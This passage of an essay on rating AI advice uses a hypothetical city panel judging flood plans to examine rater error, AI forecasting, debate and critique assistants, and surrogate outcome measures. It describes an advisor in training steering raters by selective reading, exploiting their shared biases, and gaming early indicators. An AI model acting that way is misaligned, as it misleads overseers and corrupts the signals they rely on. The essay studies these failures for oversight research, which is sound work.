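If 10% of the variance is forecastable, an official with a ρ of 0.2 has an average squared error of 0.96 times the variance, and a perfect rater has 0.90, only about 6% less. Forty-five minutes of training won't turn an official into a perfect rater, so it would have to cut the error by much less than it did for three-month questions. By the same formula, though, a small cut in error raises ρ more when ρ is low. A cut of 2% would raise it from 0.2 to 0.24.

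The evidence on thinking time is weaker. In the 2015 analysis, people who spent longer on questions before forecasting were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.30 between time and forecast error. But participants chose how long to spend, and careful or interested people may both take more time and forecast better. The link fell to −0.13 after accounting for intelligence, knowledge, training, teamwork and other kinds of effort. The times were also too short to show what a month of deliberation would add. The average was 3.6 minutes according to the paper's text, though one of its tables gives the same number in seconds.

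All of these results concern questions that closed within about 14 months. Bernard and Schoenegger, whose trials ran for at least five years, found no evidence that reading about good forecasting practice improved accuracy. They did not test teams, so teamwork could still help over longer periods.

### What four months of argument changed

The existential risk tournament also tested whether argument brings people's views closer together. Its four-stage process rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts (Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The experts began more pessimistic than the superforecasters, most of all about AI. After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts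 of existential risk*).

Ideal reasoners who exchange all their evidence should move closer to agreement. Karger and colleagues suggest that people instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely the longer it would be before they could be proved wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

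This may explain why discussion helped so much in the Good Judgment Project. Teams there argued about questions that would close in a few months, and everyone could see the scores. The officials rating a flood plan are unlikely to get that kind of feedback, since most of them will have retired by the time anyone can check whether the plan worked.

A later project brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI to work out why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that one side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Looking for such questions seems a better use of a panel's time than more debate. Officials who disagree about the marsh could ask what each of them expects to see there in year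 three.

The discussion may have helped people improve their forecasts on some questions, even though they stayed far apart on others. All the participants went through the same process, so they can't be compared with a group that skipped the arguments. But after four months of work by unusually capable people, the two sides were still so far apart that at least one of them must have been far from the best forecast, whatever it was.

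The tournament had no results to score long-range forecasts against, so it scored people partly on how well they predicted the other participants' views. Predictions, a forecasting newsletter, objects that this does not show accuracy and that the long-range forecasts "read more like opinion polls". The objection is stronger for ratings used to train an advisor. Officials who earn a bonus for predicting their colleagues' scores have a reason to copy their colleagues' mistakes. This would raise r and make the panel look more reliable while its shared errors grew.

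### Rating advice as people would after long reflection

Some proposals go much further than extra weeks of discussion. Christiano's approval-directed agents would choose actions by the rating an overseer would give them after long consideration. In the extreme case, a flood plan would get the rating the officials would give it after studying it for a thousand years without tiring and hearing every argument.

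Nobody can collect ratings made after a thousand years of thought, so a model would have to predict them. A developer could have officials score 10,000 plans after an hour's thought each, score 300 of those again after a week, and score ten after a year. The model would learn how longer thought tends to change a quick score and then extrapolate from a year to a thousand years, though no data could check that extrapolation.

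Even the shorter steps could remove some errors. An official with an hour may find each part of Riverwall's five-part story plausible and rate the plan highly. With a week, the same official might multiply the five chances and get a 44% chance that all five parts hold, or notice that the city has to rebuild the wall in year 16. The plan already contains the information needed to correct these mistakes.

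Reflection can't recover a fact that nobody has measured. Whether a restored marsh would absorb a third of the river's peak flow depends on the soil, and an official can't work out what the soil is like from the plan. Suppose a perfect reasoner could forecast 6% of the variance in outcomes from the panel's documents, and 10% with the addition of soil surveys that the city could carry out this year. However long officials reflected on the documents alone, the correlation between their ratings and the outcomes could not exceed 0.24. The surveys would raise that limit to 0.32. An official who starts at 0.2 could therefore gain more from the surveys than from unlimited reflection on the documents.

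A defender could reply that the imagined officials should also be free to order surveys. That would improve the rating, but someone would then have to carry out the surveys or predict their results, and the model can imitate the officials' reasoning about the soil without having any information about it.

Officials who deliberate for longer need more to read, and the advisor is the obvious source. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than people largely because of how much information it could deliver. An advisor that supplies a month of background reading has many more chances to influence officials than one that supplies a single plan. It can steer them without lying, by choosing which risks to explain first and which studies to leave out. If training rewards the advisor for the officials' rating at the end of the month, it will reinforce whatever choice of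 reading leads to a high rating.

The city could reduce this by having someone else choose the reading, so that the officials' beliefs about the river depend less on the advisor. It could also impose a delay between reading and rating. The effect of AI persuasion on attitudes mostly faded within 5 to 10 months, so an official who waits half a year may be less influenced by the prose. But that official will also have forgotten some of the good reasons for the plan, and the developer would get only two rounds of ratings a year.

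The tournament also raises the question of whose reflection should count. If careful people who start with different views keep them, a prediction of what "people" would conclude depends on who does the reflecting. The groups might have converged given much longer than four months, but until there is some evidence that they would, a developer's choice of who sits on the reflective panel partly determines what it concludes.

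### What a rise from 0.2 to 0.35 buys

Suppose the city does most of this well and raises ρ from 0.2 to 0.35. Averaging the ratings of 27 officials could achieve this alone, if each official has a ρ of 0.2 and r is 0.3. In the normal model, the gain from selection is proportional to ρ, so it rises by 75%.

| Average gain, in standard deviations of outcome | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
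|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| ρ = 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.35 |

With a standard deviation of $40 million, the best-rated of 100 plans would now prevent $35 million more damage than a random one, compared with $20 million before. The chance that it beats the pool's average rises from about 70% to about 82%. The extra $15 million would pay for many hours of officials' time. If ρ stayed at 0.2, the city would have to choose from about 100,000 plans to get the same improvement.

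With best-of-n, better raters also give the city some protection against rare disasters, because it can get the same average gain from fewer candidate plans. At ρ = 0.35, the best-rated of eight plans is about as good on average as the best-rated of 100 was at ρ = 0.2. If one plan in 1,000 is badly overrated, cutting the candidates from 100 to eight lowers the chance of including such a plan from almost 10% to under 1%.

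Training is different, and a small change to the earlier model of soundness and persuasion shows why. As before, officials give soundness a weight of 0.2 and persuasion a weight of 0.8, and each unit of persuasion does half a unit of damage. Luck now has a variance of 1 instead of 5, and each official also makes a random personal error with a variance of 0.21. One official's ratings have a ρ of 0.20, and averaging the ratings of a very large panel raises ρ to 0.35 by removing the personal errors.

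The larger panel does not make training safer. Raters' personal errors are random, so the reward model averages them out even with one rater per plan, and it learns the same weights of 0.2 and 0.8 in both cases. When soundness and persuasion are equally easy to change, training still lowers the average outcome by 0.2k, where k is the strength of optimization.

Suppose the city still has one official rate each plan, with the same personal errors, but teaches the officials to give soundness a third of the weight. ρ is again 0.35, but training now leaves the average outcome unchanged, and giving soundness any more weight would make training beneficial. Training can therefore do harm with one panel and not with another that has the same ρ.

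A developer who wants to train on ratings should therefore care more about which errors remain than about the size of ρ. Teaching officials to discount exact cost figures might protect the city better than hiring 26 more officials who are all impressed by such figures. Once they have learned this, though, an advisor in training will get higher ratings for whatever else still impresses them, perhaps well-drawn maps or a long list of references. The city would have to look for the new weakness after each round of training, and officials who all share it would have trouble noticing it.

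## What AI assistance for raters can add

An AI assistant might notice weaknesses that all the officials share. Before scoring Riverwall, an official could read an AI's forecast of how the plan will turn out, an AI's list of the plan's faults, or a debate between one AI defending Riverwall and another defending Stages. Any of these could reduce rater error, though not the effect of luck. Researchers have mostly tested such help on questions whose answers somebody already knew or would know within months.

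### Forecasts of a plan's results

A forecasting assistant might tell the official that the wall has a 70% chance of needing to be rebuilt before year 18, or that Riverwall will probably prevent between $60 million and $360 million of damage. The official could then use those figures instead of a guess influenced by the plan's confident wording. In 2024 AI forecasts were clearly worse than those of skilled people, but they have since improved a lot.

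The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular contests between AI forecasting bots and professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier the gap was 20 points. The score depends on how much probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap is roughly the difference between giving the right answer 73% and giving it 60%.

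| | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots' score against professionals | −11.3 | −8.9 | −17.7 | −20.0 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

The best individual people still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every single bot in the summer contest.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a different test. Several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, and one ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. The institute last collected forecasts from the superforecasters in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

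For a developer, the main advantage of AI forecasters may be their low price. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that hiring superforecasters for one problem takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. At that rate, forecasts for 1,000 flood plans would cost millions. An AI could forecast the results of all of them, and of every new plan the advisor wrote during training.

But nobody has shown that these systems can forecast decades ahead. According to Metaculus, the spring 2026 questions concerned events between January and May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A 20-year flood plan lasts about 50 times as long as that contest. ForecastBench officially ranks new systems 50 days after submission. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection to Metaculus's contests. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts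 and so has an interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* also argues that the forecasts of an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does. An AI forecasting flood damage in 2045 would have no market price to anchor to.

Habits that help with short-term forecasts may harm long-term ones. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots includes the rule that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time." *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* (2023) gives almost the same rule as an example of such a habit. A river changes little between January and May, but over 20 years the sea rises, towns upstream pave over fields, and people build houses behind the new wall. Forecasters also can't practise on such questions, because each one takes 20 years to resolve. Old questions are a poor substitute for testing AI, because recent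 training data already includes the outcomes.

The official also needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if the city builds Riverwall. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasting questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected it to improve gradually.

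Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Cities that expect the worst floods are more likely to build high walls, so a forecaster may rightly predict more flood damage in cities with walls, but that doesn't mean the walls cause damage. Alexander describes a partial solution, which is to ask for forecasts under every combination of the other factors that matter and compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but would only make an AI somewhat more expensive to use. The institute is testing whether AI can do this in *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same saved position with one decision changed.

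Officials would also have to use the forecasts well. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Forecasts by people with a frontier model of the time were 24% to 28% more accurate than forecasts by people with a weaker model that avoided making predictions. The gain was similar whether the researchers had told the frontier model to follow good forecasting practice or to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen, though one unusual question affected that comparison. Even flawed help can apparently be useful to people who know less than the assistant, but the assistant may not know more than the officials about what a marsh will do in year 15.

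### Critiques of the advice

A critique assistant would give the official a list of possible faults. For Riverwall, it might point out that the wall needs rebuilding in year 16 but the budget stops in year 15, that nothing supports the 90% figure, and that the story about investment depends on five separate steps. The assistant finds in a minute what an official could find in the plan with a week of work, so critiques should help most with errors that can be found by reading the document.

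That only works if people can tell good criticism from bad. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) summarizes a study in which researchers at Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute had 416 people check an AI's answers for factual mistakes, bias and unsafe actions, some with help from an AI assistant. Every answer had a known correct verdict. People working alone gave the right verdict 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.7% for those helped by one assistant and 64.5% for those helped by another. These averages combine two large, opposite effects. Assisted people did better than people working alone when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they caught only 20.6% of the errors, compared with 36.7% for people working alone.

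Those two effects don't cancel out when a developer trains an advisor on the verdicts. Suppose a third of the flood plans are unsound, and officials perform like the people in this study, with the first assistant's overall accuracy and the lower catch rate. The table shows how often they would approve sound and unsound plans.

| | Officials alone | Officials with help |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 62.5% | 61.7% |
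| Sound plans approved | 75% | 82% |
| Unsound plans approved | 63% | 79% |
| Correlation of approval with soundness | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Training can favour sound plans only to the extent that officials approve them more often than unsound ones. That gap falls from 12 percentage points to 3, although the officials are right about as often as before. The exact figures depend on how many plans are unsound, but with these catch rates and overall scores, the gap always shrinks. A developer who checks only overall accuracy would miss this change.

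No one yet knows the correct verdict on plans for the 2040s, and one experiment shows how people treat an assistant's opinion in that situation. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experts in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip the experts didn't know about determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

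The experts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's leans alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. When the experts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

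Both options were defensible, so none of these choices was wrong. The risk for a panel is that its members may all use the same assistant. If two officials would otherwise choose independently, and each follows a shared assistant 86% of the time, the correlation between their choices (r) is about 0.52. At that correlation, adding more officials can raise ρ to at most 39% above a single official's, compared with 83% when r is 0.3.

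### Debate between AI systems

In a debate, each AI argues for one answer and criticizes the other's case, and the rater decides which answer is right. The official would read one AI's case for Riverwall, another's case for Stages, and their replies to each other. A single persuasive advisor can leave out whatever hurts its case, but an opponent has a reason to bring it up. Debate could therefore correct the one-sidedness that honesty training tends to miss.

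Early experiments were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story to support their cases, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine.

| Judges | Without help | After a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 76% |
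| People | 60% | 88% |

Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. In the work of Wen and colleagues, by contrast, a single AI became more convincing without being right more often. Better arguing seems to favour the side with the better evidence when there is an opponent and quotations can be checked.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Weaker language models judged debates between stronger ones on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and image tasks. Judges were always more accurate with debate than when they heard from one AI that argued for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also improved on judges answering alone in the reading tasks, where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on tasks where the debaters and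 judge had the same information. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier studies.

All these questions had known answers, and the clearest gains came where a debater could point to a passage that settled the question. Some disputes about flood plans can be settled this way. The debater for Stages could quote the page where Riverwall's wall reaches the end of its design life in year 16, and any official could check it. In a dispute about the marsh, each debater could cite a real study of a different marsh, but neither could show how the river will behave in 2045. The officials would have to decide which case sounded better, so training the debaters to win would reward them for sounding better.

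A debate also exposes only flaws that at least one debater recognizes. If both AIs learned from the same reports, and those reports overstate how much water marshes absorb, the debater for Stages won't challenge the figure for Riverwall's marsh. The other debater could then state that figure confidently through any number of rounds, and officials might trust it more because it went unchallenged.

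### What wrong advice does to a rater's doubts

An official who has no idea how the marsh will perform in year 15 can leave that part of the form blank. Wrong AI advice makes people much less willing to leave a question unanswered. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

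In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. Across all conditions in which people were not paid for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when AI was available. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the experiment that measured it. Because the share of correct answers fell, people must have given up some correct answers of their own for the AI's wrong ones.

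Financial incentives helped only partly. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the second of these, where a reminder of the payment appeared with every question, people without AI declined 41% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 8%. Based on the published averages, someone without AI would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions, and someone with AI about 36 cents. Someone who declined all six would have lost nothing. People cannot always avoid the assistant's advice. In the last experiment it appeared automatically, and the effect was much the same.

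These experiments don't show how often AI advice is wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues tried newer models, which often answered most of the questions correctly. They acknowledge that people might decline more often if the AI were usually right. But a developer needs to know what happens when the assistant fails, because training can steer an advisor toward plans that the assistant gets wrong.

If raters stopped answering "I don't know", the developer would also lose the information needed to discount the least certain ratings. A wrong forecast for the marsh could lead a rater to give an 8 instead of leaving the rating blank.

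An easy precaution is to have officials record their own score and confidence before they see any AI assistance. The developer can then see what the assistance changed and keep a record of the officials' original doubts. This doesn't guarantee better final scores.

### When agreement looks like confirmation

Suppose an official reads Riverwall and gives it a 70% chance of working, and an assistant reads the same document and also says 70%. Their combined estimate should still be 70%, because they have the same evidence. If they had independent evidence of equal strength, and the chance had been even beforehand, their combined estimate should be about 84%. Giving 84% here would be correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent.

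Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when it does harm. In their model, a person and an AI each have evidence about a yes-or-no question. Each body of evidence has a log-likelihood ratio, ℓ, which is positive if it favours yes and negative if it favours no, and is further from zero when the evidence is stronger. A person who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

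ℓ_person + β · ℓ_AI

where β is the weight on the AI's evidence. With independent evidence, the ideal β is 1. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person does worse with the AI than alone if λ is greater than 1 − β/2 and the AI's capability, which measures how informative its evidence is, is below this fraction of the person's:

(β + 2λ − 2) / β

With β = 1 and λ = 0.9, any AI less than 80% as capable as the person does harm. The harm can be slight, as when a person who would be right 76.0% of the time alone is right 75.3% of the time with help from an AI half as capable. The model also implies that a weak, redundant AI does less harm to a person who trusts it less.

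*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), an article from MIT's news office, presents harm from unnoticed overlap as a key finding. That harm is a result of the model, but the paper's data don't show it occurring. Kong and colleagues analysed an existing experiment, ChatBench, in which people answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with the AI's help. People gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight, and the data ruled out the possibility that they ignored overlap completely. At that weight, the AI would cause harm only if the overlap were above about 0.86. The estimated overlaps were 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama.

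People in ChatBench could have gained by trusting the better AI, GPT-4o, more often. When they disagreed with it, they ended up following it about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that followed it 92% of the time raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. A similar rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with Llama, probably because people could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule didn't use. People undertrusted AI in ChatBench but overtrusted it in the film experiments. ChatBench participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more independent. The AI was also usually right in ChatBench, but almost never in the film experiments.

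The overlap between an official and an assistant could be far higher than in ChatBench if both learn about the river mainly from the advisor's plan. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same assumption about people who ignore overlap, and finds that ignoring it does no harm when there is none. The city can reduce the overlap by giving the assistant different material, such as gauge records, soil surveys and the histories of other cities' walls. Kong and colleagues likewise recommend training AI to supply what people lack, which in their model can improve the team even if the AI is no more accurate.

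### Assistants that share the advisor's errors

Giving the assistant different documents is not enough if it and the advisor learned what a good plan looks like from the same ratings. If the officials are too impressed by exact cost figures, a critique assistant trained on their scores will learn, as the advisor did, to treat exact figures as a strength, and its second opinions will repeat the officials' mistake.

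In the earlier model of soundness and persuasion, officials give soundness a weight of 0.2 and persuasion a weight of 0.8, and each unit of persuasion makes the outcome half a unit worse. Suppose the developer averages the officials' scores with an assistant's and trains the advisor on the result. If the two traits are equally easy to change and k is the strength of optimization, the average outcome changes by k × (combined weight on soundness − half the combined weight on persuasion). The weights for the forecasting assistants are invented.

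| Assistant | Weight on soundness | Weight on persuasion | Change in average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same ratings | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2k |
| Weak forecaster, trained on resolved questions | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Better forecaster, trained on resolved questions | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.125k |

The assistant trained on the same ratings changes nothing, however well it imitates the officials. The weak forecaster recognizes soundness no better than the officials do, but it stops training from doing harm because persuasive writing doesn't affect its forecasts. Random mistakes in those forecasts would make little difference, since a reward model averages them out.

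Training an assistant on resolved questions should produce different errors because events don't depend on how well somebody described them. An assistant that relied on every confident report would lose points whenever one turned out wrong. But it learned mostly from ordinary news reports, which nobody had optimized to mislead it. If exact figures in those reports were usually a sign of careful work, the assistant may have learned to rely on them, even though a trained advisor can produce exact figures without that work.

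Forecasters can also share errors that don't come from ratings. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, but in September AI solved one of these famous open problems in mathematics.

A city also can't solve this by consulting as many assistants as possible. In the summer Metaculus contest, the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question. Many of the extra bots were weaker. Choosing a few good assistants with different errors is more promising. One entrant in the spring contest included Grok in a group of models because its forecasts correlated less with the others'.

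For an assistant's errors to be independent of the advisor's, the developer would need to meet several conditions:

- The assistant learns from something other than the officials' ratings, and from no reward model built on them.
- It gets much of its evidence from sources the advisor didn't write or choose.
- It comes from a different underlying model where possible, since two copies of one model have the same gaps in what they know.
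- The developer doesn't choose among assistants by how much officials like their help, which would bring the officials' tastes back in.

Without waiting for the 2040s, the city can partly test whether the assistant's errors are independent of the officials'. Engineers could insert known faults into sound plans, such as leaving out the tide or listing an impossible pump capacity, and record which ones each catches. If officials miss 60% of the faults and the assistant misses 30%, about 18% should get past both if their errors are independent. If 28% get past both, the officials are also missing nearly all the faults that the assistant misses.

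This test covers only faults that the engineers know how to insert, so it can't detect a mistaken belief about marshes that the engineers share. The city would also have to repeat the test with new faults after each round of training, since an advisor can learn to produce the faults that both reviewers overlook.

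## Correcting ratings with results as they arrive

Even with good assistants, officials rate a flood plan before anyone knows how it will turn out. But some results arrive long before 2045, and older plans already have results. A developer could ask officials to rate a plan again later, predict late results from early ones, test the advisor on past decisions, or train it on forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

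### Asking for the rating again

An official who gave Riverwall a 9 this week could rate it again in six months, when the builders' bids are in, and again after the first winter. A rating given after the rater has seen some results is called a hindsight rating. It can be much lower than the original, as it was for the misleading chatbot in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting such ratings in everyday life and presents BITE, a browser extension built to do it. BITE asks people to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it happens. If they later open an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows them the conversation again and asks for a new rating. For example, a hotel confirmation might prompt someone to reconsider travel advice.

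Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those (p = 0.045). Changes in relevance, accuracy, clarity and harmfulness were not statistically significant. With five measures tested, one p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence that trust really changed.

The second rating came 44 hours after the first on average, and 69% of the conversations were about homework. Nobody trained a model on the ratings or measured outcomes. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that people may have revised their ratings because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known result as having been predictable. The study shows that developers can collect later ratings, but it doesn't show that these ratings predict outcomes better.

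Hindsight ratings also reflect luck. If a freak storm overtops a good wall in year three, officials will probably mark down the plan even if it was the best available. A reward model can average out bad luck over thousands of plans, but not over the few that cities have built.

### Predicting late results from early signs

Economists have a more systematic way to use early results. Suppose a government gives cash to randomly chosen parents of eight-year-olds and wants to know whether more of the children will finish high school. Two years later, it knows only the children's school enrolment, test scores and height. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, explain how to combine such early measures into an estimate of the late effect:

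1. In older data on other children, learn how the early measures predict graduation. A simple version fits the formula graduation = a + b₁ · enrolment + b₂ · test score + b₃ · height.
2. Apply the formula to every child in the new programme and in its control group. Each child's predicted chance of graduating is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the average for families who received cash.

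If the cash raises enrolment by 4 percentage points and the formula predicts that enrolled children are 50 points more likely to graduate, enrolment adds 2 points to the estimated effect.

The estimate is correct under three conditions. The two groups in the new programme must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early measures must predict graduation the same way in the new programme as in the old data. And the cash must affect graduation only through the early measures. If the cash also raises graduation by improving children's social skills, which nobody measured, the estimate will leave out that benefit.

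Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They fitted the formula to data from three places and applied it to the first six quarters of results from a fourth, Riverside. The estimate was close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years.

A broader test gave less encouraging results. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) used nine randomized trials of programmes ranging from cash grants in Sri Lanka to deworming in Kenya, with results 5 to 20 years after treatment. They hid the late results, estimated them from earlier ones and compared the estimates with the actual results. On average, the method underestimated the effects by about 0.05 standard deviations, roughly half the average true effect of 0.105. All ten versions they tried gave estimates that were too low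 on average, probably because the early measures left out some of the ways the programmes worked.

Missing half of every effect wouldn't change the ranking of programmes, but the method's error varied from case to case, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it could easily rank a worse programme above a better one. The test was also easier than real use, because each formula came from the control group of the same trial, whereas a city would have to learn its formula from other rivers.

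The estimate can be too high, so treating it as a reasonable lower bound, as Bernard and colleagues suggest, isn't always safe. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that successful programmes may attract further investment, and the formula then attributes the results of that investment to the early success. If towns whose pumps work well in year three tend to get money for a higher wall, early pump results will look more valuable than they are.

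### When advice is optimized to move the early signs

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) proves that if the method's assumptions hold, the policy with the highest surrogate index is also the best policy in the long run. But an advisor trained to raise the index can find plans for which the assumptions fail.

Suppose that in records of old flood schemes, each 10% fall in insurance claims during the first three years went with $20 million less damage over 20 years, because better defences reduced both. An advisor rewarded for predicted savings could recommend higher deductibles, which would discourage residents from claiming. If claims fell by 30%, a formula based on the old records would predict savings of $60 million even though the river flooded as much as before, which is an example of causal Goodhart. The underestimates in the nine trials came from programmes that nobody had designed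 to raise a surrogate index, so they don't show that the index would also be too low for an advisor trained to raise it.

Online platforms face the same problem because they test thousands of changes a year, mostly for a few weeks or less, but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. In one participant's hypothetical example, a platform might find that users' activity at 7 days predicted their activity at 60 days in past experiments. If a team then raised 7-day activity by sending notifications every seven days, it would no longer predict 60-day activity in the same way.

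The experts thought that the early and late effects of ordinary product changes rarely point in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with 63-day results about 95% of the time across 200 tests at Netflix. But the early data identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results showed were worth launching.

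Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. An advisor rewarded for one-month results would have learned to recommend clickbait. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that platforms need at least some long experiments to check their early measures, but for flood plans such an experiment takes 20 years.

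### Testing an advisor on past decisions

A developer could avoid the wait by backtesting the advisor on a case whose results are already known. For example, the developer could give it only the documents a city had in 2005 and ask it to predict how well the city's flood scheme would work. But results exist only for the scheme the city built, so backtesting can't score a different plan that the advisor would have proposed. The advisor may also have read about the results during its training.

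Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model how much this leakage helps. Suppose the advisor would honestly have given a flood a 30% chance, and the flood happened. Its squared error would be 0.49. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the error falls to 0.12. More generally, moving a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a share

w · (2 − w)

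of the squared error. Half a memory therefore gives 75% of the benefit of a complete one. Leakage inflates scores most for surprising events that the training data covered well, which makes a famous flood that nobody expected a particularly poor test.

The usual check for leaked answers compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie ran this kind of check on five leading models, using only events from after their training, which they could not have memorized. Four still appeared to have leaked answers, because training data is legitimately more informative about the period just after it ends than about later periods. A better check is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff date, or to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events. For a scheme from 2005, the comparison model's training would have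 to exclude everything from the following 20 years, which would make it too outdated to resemble a current advisor.

Telling the advisor to ignore what happened after 2005 doesn't work either. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from before a cutoff. Web search adds another leak. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that search engines' date filters let through old pages with later updates. Even after the stricter filtering in *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 search results revealed later facts. If leaks are independent, an advisor that reads 50 such results has about an even chance of seeing at least one leak.

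### Training on forecasts that have resolved

Leakage is easier to avoid with recent events. A developer can take a model whose training ended in June, ask it about July using only articles from June, and reward it according to what happened. The reward is usually a proper scoring rule, which pays the most on average for stating one's true belief. One example is the log score, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

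y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)

Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of −0.61 for saying 70% and −0.93 for saying 95%. The extra confidence might impress a panel, but it lowers the expected reward here.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 such questions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) later trained the larger GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions and compared five scoring rules. The table shows results with the log score on questions the models had not trained on. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

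| Model and test | Brier score before | After | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 965 news questions | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.110 | 0.043 |

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that always answering 50% scores 0.25 on this scale, so Qwen3-32B had almost no measurable skill before training. After training, it beat a model seven times its size, which scored 0.211.

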